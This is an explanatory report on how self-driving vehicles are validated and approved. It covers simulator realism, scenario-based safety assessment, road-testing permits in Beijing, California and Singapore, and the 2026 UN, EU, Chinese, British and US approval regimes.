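The third step needs both comparisons because a small error can reverse a result. In the earlier cut-in with a 12-metre gap and a closing speed of 8 m/s, the taxi can avoid a crash if it starts braking after 0.75 seconds, but not after one second. If the simulator leaves out a quarter-second delay in the real brakes, the taxi avoids the crash in simulation but not on the track. With a 30-metre gap, the delay only raises the braking needed from 1.3 to 1.5 m/s².

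Waabi reduces its comparison to a single score. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, describes how the company reconstructs real truck drives in its simulator, runs the same software and measures how far apart the two paths are:

realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

Urtasun rejects the easier method of comparing overall statistics, such as how often the truck brakes hard. The totals could match even if the simulated truck braked for imaginary pedestrians and the real one for imaginary bits of tyre.

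Waabi reports a score of 99.7 per cent, which Urtasun calls "irrefutable evidence" that the simulator is faithful. That claim is too strong. If the error is measured relative to the length of the drive, 0.3 per cent over 500 metres is 1.5 metres, enough to turn a near miss into a crash. The five examples in the article, which score between 99.0 and 99.8 per cent, are all routine lane changes or merges. A regulator would also need to know how often the truck got the same result, pass or fail, in simulation and in reality on difficult tests.

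Of the 235 studies in the 2026 review, 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions, and only eight reported pass and fail rates or how often a human took over.

### A gap measured on a small car

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran matched tests of two driving systems with a small robotic car on indoor tracks. The modular system used lidar to find obstacles and then planned a path around them. The end-to-end system was a single neural network that turned camera images into driving commands.

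Both systems passed every run on an easy course, in simulation and in reality. The table shows how many runs in harder conditions ended with the car hitting an obstacle or leaving the lane.

| System and course | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, obstacles on and just after a bend | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, same course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
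| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The simulator overestimated how well the modular system would perform and underestimated the end-to-end system. In the unfamiliar room, it overestimated the end-to-end system too. A regulator could not correct for this by making the simulated test stricter, because the errors went in both directions.

The team also measured how far each path strayed from the real one, using the Fréchet distance. This is the length of the shortest lead that would let a person follow one path and a dog the other, with neither turning back. For the end-to-end system on the bend course, the distance was 3.25 metres in simulation and 0.30 metres in mixed reality, on a track only about 4 metres across.

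To find the cause of the modular system's failures, the researchers gave it the obstacles' true positions. The system then passed all eight runs in both settings, and the distance between the simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. The failures therefore came from detecting the obstacles, which the Autoware trial left out.

The simulated car also turned left too tightly, with a radius 0.81 metres smaller than the real car's 1.79 metres. Using the real car in the vehicle-in-the-loop test removed that error, but the end-to-end system still failed all five runs because it was receiving simulated images.

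The car was tiny, the obstacles never moved and there were few runs, so these failure rates don't show how accurate a commercial simulator is. If four of the modular system's 16 simulated and real runs had been bound to fail in either setting, there would be about a 4 per cent chance that all four would be real runs. The experiment with the true positions makes chance a less likely explanation.

### The UN's five kinds of evidence

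The UN vehicle forum's New Assessment/Test Method (NATM) combines simulation, track tests and road tests with an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring after deployment. The forum adopted guidelines for it in June 2023, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *New Assessment/Test Method for Automated Driving (NATM) Guidelines* (2022). The rules approved in 2026 also call for all five methods, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

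The forum wants all three kinds of test because each can miss the same fault. Suppose a taxi's cameras often fail to pick out a motorcycle cutting in at dusk. A simulator that gives the driving software the motorcycle's position directly will not reveal the problem, and one that generates unusually clear camera images may not either. A track test will reveal it, but only if somebody thinks to stage that situation. A few weeks of road testing may not include a motorcycle cutting in close to the taxi at dusk.

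Auditors might notice that the company never analysed the hazard. They examine how it identifies risks, designs against them and manages safety throughout the vehicle's life. DGITM considers this combination of risk assessment, design and the maker's own testing much stronger evidence than a limited number of tests. But sound procedures don't show that this taxi will brake for this motorcycle. Monitoring would eventually reveal the fault, but only after the public had been exposed to it. Monitoring also depends on data that makers may not have. In 2023, the carmakers' association OICA noted that emergency services, not manufacturers, know how many people a crash has injured.

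The five also support one another. Track runs help validate the simulator, simulation shows which cases are worth staging on the track, and road driving supplies scenarios that nobody had listed.

Tests in simulation, on a track and on public roads are less independent than they look if they all rely on the same simulator. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) finds that existing methods for judging credibility depend largely on what suppliers report about their own models, and suit single models better than the chains of models that make up a driving simulator. According to GlobalAutoRegs, guidance proposed for the UN rules would let an authority run its confirmatory tests virtually, within the limits of the simulation tools. If the authority uses the maker's simulator, it will repeat the maker's errors, so it should at least choose some of the track runs that are matched with simulated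 ones.

### One assessment from scenario to verdict

In *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025), Op den Camp and de Gelder of TNO, a Dutch research organisation, set out a procedure for this kind of assessment. They do not apply it to a vehicle, so the numbers in this example, in which other vehicles cut in front of a taxi, are invented.

The maker first describes the taxi's operational design domain (ODD) and the requirements the taxi must meet. It then searches several scenario databases through a shared interface, which European projects are developing so that a maker isn't limited to one country's recordings. It chooses cut-ins from the results, including some that are hard for this particular taxi and common ones that show how the taxi performs across the ODD.

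Suppose this produces 2,000 concrete cut-ins. The maker runs them all in simulation and repeats 40 on a track to check the simulator and test the real brakes and sensors. It also drives the taxi on public roads to see how it handles ordinary cut-ins. TNO's procedure does not set how much of the testing to do in each place.

How the maker presents the results depends on the requirement. For a specific requirement, such as a minimum following distance, the maker supplies a table listing every test as a pass or fail. For a general one, such as avoiding foreseeable and preventable collisions, it needs an argument backed by statistics. "Soft" requirements, such as holding a steady course to avoid confusing other drivers, have no exact measure, so the maker describes how the taxi behaves, and the authority can review the reports and carry out spot checks.

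Op den Camp and de Gelder also combine the results into an estimate of risk, much like the earlier calculation of deaths:

risk = Σ (exposure × chance of a crash × severity)

Exposure comes from recorded traffic, and the chance of a crash from simulation. Severity here is the chance that a crash seriously injures someone.

| Cut-in | Exposure per million miles | Chance of a crash | Severity | Serious injuries per million miles |
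|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20,000 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Moderate | 500 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Severe | 5 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.020 |

Severe cut-ins are about one in 4,100 of the total but account for 95 per cent of the risk. If the track runs show that the real brakes respond late, and the chance of a crash in a severe cut-in is really 8 per cent, the total risk rises from 0.021 to 0.041.

The maker puts all this into its safety case, and the approval authority decides whether to allow the taxi on the road, perhaps at first for a large trial. One possible standard is a positive risk balance, which means that the taxi causes fewer injuries and deaths than a modern car with a human driver. If human drivers cause 0.03 serious injuries per million miles in cut-ins, the taxi meets the standard on the simulator's figures but fails it on the corrected ones. Even if the total is low, the assessors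 must also check that the taxi responded appropriately in every test scenario and that the scenarios covered the ODD.

After approval, monitoring should show whether the taxi responds on the road as it did in the tests, and whether it meets situations missing from the databases, such as a new kind of scooter. Monitoring would be a slow way to discover that the 4 per cent figure was wrong, because at five severe cut-ins per million miles, the fleet would have to drive 20 million miles to meet 100 of them.

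## Permits to test on public roads

In TNO's procedure, the maker tests its self-driving taxi on public roads before anyone has approved it. This is hard to avoid, because simulators and test tracks leave out too much of real traffic to show that the taxi is safe there. But a regulator that allows these tests exposes the public to the mistakes of an unproven taxi.

The usual answer is to proceed in stages. A company starts with a trained driver at the wheel and a small area. If that goes well, it may drive in more places or with less human supervision, until the driver's seat is empty. The first stage is tolerable because a crash usually needs two failures, one by the software and one by the person watching it:

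crashes = miles × dangerous errors per mile × share of errors the driver fails to catch

Suppose an early version of the taxi makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles, and its driver catches 99 of every 100. Over 50,000 miles, it would make 50 errors and cause half a crash on average. With nobody at the wheel, the same software would crash 50 times. To remove the driver and keep the average at half a crash, the maker would have to cut the error rate to one in 100,000 miles.

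At the first stage, then, safety depends more on the driver than on the software, and regulators' early requirements reflect this.

### Beijing's driving exam

In February 2018, Beijing published a syllabus for an exam that a vehicle had to pass before testing on public roads. *Beijing Unveils Exam Syllabus for Road Testing Self-Driving Cars* (Liao) describes the exam as harder than the one for human drivers. The car had to obey at least five road signs, turn round on a narrow road, stop and restart on a slope, and follow a police officer's gestures through an intersection. It had three and a half minutes to reverse into a parking space and a minute and a half to parallel park.

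The parking limits have little to do with safety. The police gestures are a better choice, since a car that ignores them could drive into the scene of an accident. The driver also had to be able to switch off the system and stop the car in under two seconds, which may have been the most important item on the syllabus for a car with a test driver on board.

Cars also had to complete 5,000 km (about 3,100 miles) on a closed test field, and their drivers needed at least 50 hours of training, according to Xinhua's *Beijing releases licenses for self-driving car road testing* (2018). Baidu received licence plates that March, valid for 30 days on 33 roads on the outskirts, totalling 105 km.

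Beijing's permits had five levels, T1 to T5, and Baidu obtained the first T4 permits in 2019. SAE's levels of automation describe what a system is designed to do, while an exam measures how well it does it. If the permits depended on exam results, Shen, a reporter for TechNode, can't be quite right to match the five permit levels to SAE's. Shen also calls Baidu the first company to qualify for public roads, although its cars had been on them since 2018.

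At the time, the T4 permit allowed testing only in a closed pilot zone in Yizhuang, in the south of the city. Before any road could open for tests, the district government had to assess its traffic, the likely effects of testing and the precautions available. Passing a harder exam therefore did not guarantee a car access to more difficult roads.

### Which of Beijing's rules still apply

Beijing soon changed the 5,000 km requirement. Rules from December 2019, published by the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology, let a first batch of up to five cars share the distance. Each car had to drive at least 100 km, one had to drive at least 1,000 km, and the company could supplement the driving with simulation. The cars had to have the same software and sensors, so it made sense to let them share the distance, though it would not for human learners.

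Rules from November 2020 added more scrutiny. An outside organisation inspected the cars, experts watched a demonstration, and a joint working group of city agencies decided on applications, according to the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology. A company had to drive 5,000 km on public roads before it could apply for more than five cars at once. If a spot check found a major upgrade to the driving system, the city would treat the upgrade as a serious violation.

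Tests without a driver came later, on one type of road at a time. In January 2025, Pony.ai began tests with nobody in the driver's seat on nearly 90 km of expressways and ring roads, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Launches Unmanned Autonomous Driving Tests on Expressways and Highways* (2025). The cars could use the airport routes from 7 am to 1 am, but the routes to a main railway station only from 9 am to 5 pm.

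The main law in force is the Beijing Autonomous Vehicle Regulation, which took effect on 1 April 2025. Under the Regulation, companies go through road testing, demonstration use, and a safety assessment before applying to run a pilot service on public roads (Huanqiu, *《北京市自动驾驶汽车条例》将于2025年4月1日施行*). It also introduced annual inspections and penalties for testing without approval (James, 2025, *Beijing introduces new regulations to promote autonomous driving*). By the time it took effect, 33 companies had permits for nearly 900 vehicles.

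The 2018 mileage rule no longer applies in its original form. It is less clear whether the 2025 Regulation kept the shared 5,000 km and the T levels. Beijing has also been revising its closed-site test. A March 2025 draft standard, Beijing Municipal Administration for Market Regulation's *Technical specification for closed test site of intelligent connected vehicle*, covers pedestrians, surrounding vehicles, emergency avoidance, takeovers and tests without a driver. Night and bad-weather tests appear only in an informative annex. Beijing Municipal Government's *《智能网联汽车封闭试验场地测试技术规范 第1部分：乘用车》北京市地方标准编制说明* lists Baidu and Pony.ai, whose cars have to take such tests, among the organisations that drafted the standard.

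### California's three permits

California does not require autonomous vehicles to pass a state-run driving test. Under its 2018 rules, a manufacturer that wanted to deploy a vehicle had to certify that it had tested the vehicle and was satisfied that the vehicle was safe, according to PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018). The rules adopted in April 2026 require much more evidence, but manufacturers still design the tests.

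For the first permit, California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* requires the maker to test the vehicle under controlled conditions that resemble each intended operational design domain (ODD) as closely as practicable. The maker must then reasonably determine that the vehicle is safe to operate in each ODD. The order does not list scenarios or set a pass mark.

It is far more specific about the test driver. The driver must have held a licence for three years without causing an injury crash, and must have no drink-driving conviction in the past ten. The training must include practice in recovering from hazardous situations.

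The table shows what each permit requires, besides a safety case, for a driverless vehicle weighing up to 10,000 pounds.

| Permit | Human's role | Autonomous miles needed first | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Watches the road and takes over if necessary | None on public roads | Tests under controlled conditions, qualified drivers, $5 million to cover damages |
| Driverless testing | Helps remotely | 50,000 with a driver | System failures, collisions and hard braking over the past year; plans for remote support and for dealing with the emergency services |
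| Deployment | Helps remotely | Another 50,000 without a driver | Collisions, hard braking and immobilisations over the past year |

An immobilisation occurs when a vehicle stops in a traffic lane and stays there until somebody retrieves or drives it. Level 3 cars, which keep a person in the driver's seat, can go directly from the first permit to deployment.

California's DMV can consult outside experts about a safety case. It asks for a description of how the evidence supports the case because the full evidence can be "highly technical and voluminous", according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. Before approving deployment, the DMV must be satisfied that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules don't define, as the law firm Covington notes in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Robotaxi companies must also meet separate requirements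 from the state's utilities commission.

The DMV can return a company to an earlier stage by cutting its fleet, shortening its operating hours or requiring a test driver again. It can also suspend a permit, as it did with the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023.

### Trucks, longer hours and new software

Until April 2026, California did not allow autonomous vehicles over 10,000 pounds. Makers of heavy trucks can now apply, but they need 500,000 test miles with a driver and another 500,000 without one. Up to 400,000 miles at each stage may come from other states, so Covington puts the minimum in California at 200,000 miles across both stages.

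Driverless trucks must keep to specified routes. They may use local roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less only on a direct route between places such as depots, freight terminals and charging stations. They may not carry oversize loads, bulk liquids or, with few exceptions, passengers. The California Teamsters, a union, vowed to challenge the rules in court.

A company has to apply again to change its driverless testing permit in any of seven ways, which include adding new areas, new types of road, different hours or a top speed more than 15 mph higher. For a light vehicle, the application requires 25,000 miles of testing with a driver.

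New driving software is not among the seven changes that require a new application, although California DMV requires makers to state the software version when they register a test vehicle. A company therefore has to apply again to run its taxis an hour later at night, but not to replace their driving software. Beijing's 2020 rules were much stricter about software changes. California's approach lets a company fix a dangerous fault without waiting for 25,000 miles of tests, but it leaves the maker to check that the new version is at least as safe as the one used to get the permit.

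### Singapore's test centre

In Singapore, every autonomous vehicle must pass an assessment at CETRAN, an independent test centre at Nanyang Technological University, before it drives on public roads, according to the Land Transport Authority's *Autonomous Vehicles*. CETRAN then makes a recommendation to the authority, which decides.

Milestone 1 tests basic manoeuvres on a closed circuit. *How self-driving vehicles are tested before hitting the road* (Loi, 2025) describes a run in which a vehicle met a person on a zebra crossing, a jaywalking dummy and another dummy standing in the road. *LTA reveals how AVs are tested before hitting Singaporean roads* (AfMA) reports that the test also covers the human, as Beijing's exam does, and includes manual takeovers and emergency stops. Milestone 2 adds simulation, a document review, harder manoeuvres and a drive on the road. Vehicles still in development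 need it for complex deployments, such as those in heavy traffic.

The two milestones also differ in what counts as good driving. *Main Challenges in Deploying Autonomous Fleets*, a set of slides by CETRAN's programme director, de Boer, shows a vehicle approaching a place where it may have to stop. At Milestone 1 the vehicle can hold its speed and then brake, but at Milestone 2 it should first slow gently, like a driver lifting off the accelerator. Slowing early gives it more time to respond and lets it brake less sharply. Milestone 2 therefore rewards the kind of anticipation at issue when the Waymo taxi hit the child in Santa Monica.

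A vehicle must also pass a Deployment Readiness Assessment on its actual route before it can operate without anyone on board. A member of parliament asked for the specific standards in May 2026. The minister's answer, *LTA's Quantifiable Safety Metrics and AV Standards Governing AI Decision-Making* (Singapore Ministry of Transport, 2026), included driving a "sufficient distance" without safety operators needing to intervene and being able to handle various traffic scenarios. It gave no figures, so outsiders don't know how well a vehicle has to do on these measures to pass.

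Singapore also gives credit for experience elsewhere. A model that has operated in similar services for at least a year, with several vehicles, can reach driverless deployment without Milestone 2. This is reasonable if the streets are alike, but a year in a quiet foreign suburb would be weak evidence of how the model would drive in central Singapore.

### What the miles show

California's 50,000 miles is less demanding than it sounds. Ten taxis averaging 20 mph for ten hours a day would finish in 25 days.

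At the invented cut-in rates from the TNO example, those taxis would meet about 1,000 mild cut-ins and 25 moderate ones in 50,000 miles, with a 78 per cent chance of meeting no severe ones. That distance is enough to reveal a taxi that handles everyday traffic badly, but too short to show much about how it handles the situations in which people are most likely to get hurt.

The mileage rule also cannot show that the error rate has fallen far enough to remove the driver. The target in the example at the start of this section was one dangerous error per 100,000 miles. A taxi that made dangerous errors twice as often would still have a 37 per cent chance of completing 50,000 miles without one. The mileage rule therefore works best as a minimum, and most of the justification for removing the driver should come from the safety case and the simulator and track tests.

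In the driverless stage, the software may drive exactly as before, but nobody on board can help when it gets stuck, so this stage tests the remote staff and the taxi's ability to stop somewhere sensible. California's reporting requirements reflect this difference. A company applying for driverless testing must report the system failures that made its drivers take over, and a company applying to deploy driverless vehicles must report immobilisations.

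### Why takeover counts compare poorly

California used to require companies to report disengagements, which are times when autonomous mode was switched off during a test. Dividing miles driven by disengagements gives a simple score, but ranking companies by it may be misleading.

The score depends heavily on where a company tests. Suppose company A tests in a crowded city centre, where its cars meet 40 blocked lanes per 1,000 miles and its drivers take over at one of them. Company B tests in a suburb, where its cars meet one blocked lane per 1,000 miles and its drivers take over at half of them. B has half as many takeovers per mile as A, but its drivers are 20 times as likely to take over at a blocked lane. A 40-fold difference in how often cars meet blocked lanes is realistic, given General Motors' figures for San Francisco and Phoenix.

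The number of takeovers also depends on the drivers' instructions. One company may tell its drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble, and another may tell them to wait until a crash seems likely. Even with the same software, the first company will report more takeovers. If a permit depends on the count, a company can improve it most easily by telling drivers to wait longer, which regulators should not encourage.

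Some companies have also driven too little for a count to be informative. In 2018, eight companies tested in Beijing, and Baidu drove 91 per cent of the total distance, according to the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's *北京市自动驾驶车辆道路测试2018年度工作报告*. Didi's two cars covered 78 km between them.

Takeover counts are more useful for comparing one company's software versions than for comparing companies. If the company's cars keep to the same streets and its drivers follow the same instructions, a fall in takeovers from one version to the next is fair evidence of progress.

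California dropped disengagement reports in its 2026 rules because, the California DMV said, they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Since around the end of August, companies have had to report only takeovers in response to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from driving reliably. They must report these even if a simulation suggests no crash would have followed.

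This removes routine takeovers from the count, but companies now have to judge what counts as a malfunction. Suppose a test driver grabs the wheel because the taxi doesn't give up its right of way at a roundabout, as happened with Autoware in simulation. The company could argue that the software was working as designed, so there was no malfunction to report. The reporting form lists the actions of other road users as a possible cause, which suggests that the DMV would want the takeover reported. Two companies could still read the definition differently.

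Hard braking is easier to define. California DMV requires a report when a vehicle brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and loses at least 3 m/s, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or higher. The speed-limit condition excludes many city streets, including the 25 mph zone where the Waymo taxi hit the child. The count can also mislead, because a taxi that brakes too weakly will have few reportable events. For example, Autoware's crash with the left-turning car would not have counted as a hard-braking event.

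The details in each report are more informative than the total. Each report gives the distance to the object and the closing speed when braking began, which a reader can use to calculate how hard the taxi needed to brake. If a taxi braked at 6 m/s² for something 40 metres away with a closing speed of 10 m/s, it needed only 1.25 m/s² and probably overreacted. For a takeover after a system failure, the DMV can also demand up to 30 seconds of sensor data and video from before the driver stepped in, which a reviewer can use to see what the taxi was about to do.

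## Approval for deployment: fixed tests or a safety case

A company that has finished its road tests usually needs an authority's approval before its taxis can carry the public without a driver. The authority can give every vehicle the same test, or it can judge the company's argument that its vehicle is safe.

In a fixed test, every vehicle faces the same cases and the same pass marks. An authority might send a dummy car into the lane 10 metres ahead of each taxi, at a closing speed of 5 m/s, and refuse approval to any taxi that hits it. The testers don't need to know how the taxi works or why its maker believes it is safe.

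In a safety case, the maker chooses the evidence and argues from it. It might claim that its taxi avoids every cut-in that a competent and careful driver would avoid on the streets where it will operate. It would have to argue that its recordings cover the cut-ins on those streets, that its simulator is accurate enough, and that the simulated taxi did at least as well as the reference driver. The authority audits this reasoning and spot-checks it, for example by picking 20 of the simulated cut-ins and asking the maker to repeat them on a track.

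The US federal government uses neither method because it does not approve vehicles before they are sold. Under self-certification, the manufacturer certifies that a vehicle meets federal safety standards and can then sell it. The regulator can investigate and require a recall later.

| | Fixed test | Safety case | US self-certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the cases | The authority | Mostly the maker | The maker, beyond what federal standards specify |
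| Who decides whether the vehicle passes | The authority, by a published rule | The authority, by judging the argument | The maker |
| When the authority can first object | Before deployment | Before deployment | Usually after deployment |

Some approval systems combine fixed tests with a safety case. UN Regulation No. 157, for example, has a formula for when a vehicle must avoid hitting a car that cuts in front of it, and also requires the manufacturer to analyse hazards.

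### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN vehicle forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems (ADS), and both rely mainly on the safety case. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 treaty whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) comes under a 1998 treaty that includes countries that do not use such approvals, notably the US.

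The UN regulation and the global technical regulation (GTR) share a technical foundation and cover automated driving systems from level 3 upwards, according to *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a post on the law firm Covington's blog Inside Global Tech. Regulation 185 applies to cars, buses, vans and lorries, and to two classes of light four-wheeled vehicle.

Sidley and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) describe what the January 2026 draft of the GTR would require from a maker:

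- A safety management system, which sets out who is responsible for safety and how the company controls hazards, from development until after the vehicles are on the road. It extends to suppliers, and both internal and external auditors check it periodically.
- A description of the operational design domain (ODD), including its geographic limits.
- Results from simulation, track and road tests, with evidence that each setting is credible. For simulation, the paperwork goes as far as the qualifications of individual staff.
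- The safety case, which describes the system and its safety concept, then sets out claims, arguments and evidence that the risk is not unreasonable. Somebody independent has to review it.
- Processes for monitoring the vehicles in service, and an on-board recorder for safety-related data.

The authority audits the management system, decides whether the test settings are credible, and assesses the safety case. It may also run its own confirmatory tests, including on public roads. The Alliance points out that the draft left these tests up to each country and did not define the scenarios precisely. One authority could therefore stage a hundred cut-ins and another none.

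Most of the last changes to Regulation 185 before the vote were editorial, such as renumbering paragraphs, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). A few changed the requirements for recording data and for what the system does when it can't continue driving.

In March 2026, Japan's representative, who co-chairs the group that drafted both texts, told the forum that the texts rely less on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria" than on management systems, safety cases and monitoring.

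Regulation 157 has an exact rule for cut-ins, but Sidley found no objective, quantitative performance requirement in the draft GTR. For example, when a collision is unavoidable, the ADS must "aim to mitigate its severity". The draft doesn't specify how much the vehicle should slow down.

The rules also leave gaps between what makers must do and what authorities must check. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in September 2026, UK officials identified requirements in Regulation 185 that have no specific provision for assessing them, and assessment provisions that match no requirement. The officials asked whether to align the assessment section with the rest, simplify it or remove it. Until the forum settles this, an authority with no instructions for checking a requirement must devise its own check or rely on the maker's word, and authorities in different countries may choose differently.

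### Which countries the rules bind

Under the United Nations notice described earlier, the members of the 1958 treaty will automatically adopt Regulation 185 at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, unless more than a fifth of them object. The regulation will not bind countries that object or give notice that they won't start applying it on that date.

The treaty's members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. Once they apply the regulation, an approval granted by one is valid in the others. At a meeting in January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the draft's rules on the competence of approval authorities also covered authorities that only receive another country's approvals. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK's representative answered that the rules covered only the authority granting the approval.

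Mutual recognition of approvals is practical, since Switzerland should not need its own simulation experts to accept a vehicle that Germany has assessed. But a maker could take its safety case to whichever authority it expects to be easiest to satisfy, and the other members would normally have to accept the result. Fixed tests reduce this problem because any competent laboratory that stages the same cut-in should reach much the same verdict, while two authorities might disagree about the same 1,000-page safety case.

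GTR 26 does not bind any country directly. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), which asked for views on the draft, explains that after a vote in favour, each member of the 1998 treaty should start a national process to adopt some or all of the text. A member that finds it can't should notify the forum in writing. Members can also set stricter rules of their own.

Both texts will probably change. A new workshop on applying them first met in October 2026, and the drafting group is planning a second phase of work. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules as a beginning, not "the definitive validation" of the technology.

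### The EU, China and Britain

The EU's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs type approval for the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles. In type approval, an authority must approve a model before the maker can sell it. The regulation's current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026.

The EU regulation combines the two methods. An authority assesses the maker's safety concept and audits its management system, and the regulation also prescribes situations for testing, including the cut-ins described earlier. A collision is unavoidable in some of these situations, so the authority can't require the vehicle to avoid every collision and has to judge how well it responded.

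Inside Global Tech (2026) expected the EU to add Regulation 185 to its approval system soon after the UN vote. Makers would then need approval under the regulation to sell vehicles at level 3 or above. Inside Global Tech also reported that on 4 November 2026, three committees of the European Parliament proposed EU-wide rules to make testing and deployment easier.

China has chosen a mandatory national standard, GB 44721-2026, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. In January 2026, China's representative told the UN working party that the corresponding national regulation was based on the draft GTR, with additional and more detailed provisions to suit China's system. A maker that sells in both China and Europe therefore can't assume that a safety case written for Regulation 185 will satisfy the Chinese authorities.

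Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out a "self-driving test". A vehicle satisfies the test if it has a feature designed to let it travel autonomously and can do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously when equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. The Act does not list scenarios or set a pass mark. Ministers decide whether a vehicle satisfies the test, guided by a statement of safety principles that must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The British test is therefore closer to a safety case than to the Michigan driving test.

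The Act also provides for permits to run automated passenger services. The government brought these forward to 2026 for pilots, ahead of the full authorisation scheme, but London's first robotaxi service still had a driver. A company that keeps a legally responsible driver at the wheel can carry passengers under the ordinary rules for hired cars, so it can start before showing that the system is safe on its own. To run the same service with nobody in the driver's seat, it needs a permit, which depends on an official judgement about the software.

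### The federal position in the United States

In the US, an automated driving system (ADS) does not need federal approval before deployment. Federal safety standards are binding, but they mostly cover the vehicle's equipment and crash protection. Inside Global Tech found no federal safety rule for ADS in force in May 2026.

NHTSA has since been working on voluntary guidance. It opened a year-long consultation on 31 July 2026 and plans to publish draft chapters one at a time. The proposed topics include safety cases, behavioural competencies, roadworks and remote assistance.

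NHTSA is also adapting its existing standards. In March 2026, it proposed changing the rule on displays that show the driver which gear the car is in, because a vehicle without manual controls has no driver to read them (NHTSA, 2026). Changes like this remove obstacles to selling driverless vehicles, but they don't add a test of how the vehicles drive.

Congress is considering the SELF DRIVE Act, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026. The bill would expand NHTSA's authority over vehicles with automated driving systems and aims to replace differing state rules with a federal framework. For now, any official approval before deployment comes from states such as California.

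The US supported the UN rules, but Sidley thinks the US "almost certainly" won't copy the GTR into its own regulations. One reason is that US law requires federal vehicle standards to be objective, so that a maker can tell from a measurement whether its vehicle complies. The requirement to be "at least as safe as a competent and careful driver" doesn't specify such a measurement.

The law calls for an objective standard, something close to a fixed test, and writing one is also difficult. The Alliance quotes NHTSA's admission in January 2025 that the "data, methods, and metrics" for ADS performance standards "do not yet exist". The Alliance suggests that NHTSA could instead require safety cases through a separate kind of regulation, similar to those that already make companies keep records and report crashes. NHTSA would still have to decide whether to read the safety cases before or after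 deployment.

### What fixed tests do well

In February 2026, Consumer Reports (2026), a non-profit that tests products, argued in its comments to NHTSA on the draft GTR that comparing a vehicle with an imaginary human driver is not enough. It said that makers need objective criteria to certify against, and that NHTSA needs them to check compliance when somebody questions a vehicle's safety.

A fixed test supplies such criteria. If two companies' taxis face the same 50 cut-ins, and one passes all of them while the other fails ten, people without engineering training can see which did better, and the second company can't change its result by writing a good report.

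The idea is also popular. In a Consumer Reports survey of 2,130 US adults in December 2024, 59 per cent strongly supported and 20 per cent somewhat supported a "vision test" to show that autonomous vehicles detect and respond to people and objects as well as a human driver would. The survey shows demand for a test that people can understand, but it doesn't show that such a test would identify dangerous vehicles.

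Fixed tests also give makers certainty. The Alliance, whose members include carmakers and autonomous-vehicle developers, complains that the draft GTR calls for a safety case to cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations but doesn't specify how many are enough. It fears an "infinite test space" in which a company never knows when it has finished. It wants objective, scenario-based measures and acceptance criteria, which are the components of a fixed test.

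A fixed test is narrow, however. Suppose an authority requires 50 cases, half of which involve pedestrians at city junctions. The authority would learn a lot about an urban taxi but almost nothing about a lorry that drives only on motorways. The lorry's worst hazard might be a tyre in its lane at night, which the list doesn't include. The authority could write separate tests for lorries, airport shuttles and delivery robots, but it would always be writing tests for products that makers had already developed.

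Fixed tests also become outdated. If officials chose the test cases before electric scooters became common, a driverless taxi could pass them all and still misjudge how fast a scooter is approaching. To add a scooter test, officials would have to agree on the scooter's speed, its path and the pass mark, which is slow when the regulation is international.

A safety case can cover the scooter as soon as the maker notices it. The draft GTR would require the maker to update its hazard analysis with what it learns on the road. A safety case can also cover matters that no track test would reveal, such as whether the remote staff have enough training or whether a supplier has changed the software in a sensor.

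The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) values this flexibility. It notes that a maker could start with a safety case for a small, well-mapped area and extend that case as evidence accumulates. The approval can then match the vehicle's planned use.

### How much depends on the assessor

Consumer Reports warned that without meaningful independent evaluation, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations", in which the maker explains why its vehicle is safe and nobody else checks its reasons.

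A simple calculation shows how much the check matters. Suppose the conclusion of a safety case depends on ten claims, all of which must be true, and each has a 5 per cent chance of containing a serious mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one claim is wrong is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

If an assessor finds some share of the mistakes and the maker corrects them, the risk falls:

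| Share of mistakes the assessor finds | Chance that a mistake remains |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| 20% | 34% |
| 50% | 22% |
| 80% | 10% |

The same document can therefore deserve much more or less trust depending on who assessed it. A weak assessor hardly reduces the risk, but the approval certificate will look the same as one based on a strong assessor's review.

The assessor's skill also matters in spot checks. Suppose a maker simulates 2,000 cut-ins and reports that the taxi passed them all, but the taxi would fail 100 of them on a track. An assessor who tests 20 cases at random has a 36 per cent chance of missing every failure. If the failures are all among the 200 hardest cases, an assessor who tests just five cases, picked at random from those 200, has only a 3 per cent chance of missing them all. But the assessor has to understand the system well enough to know which cases are hardest.

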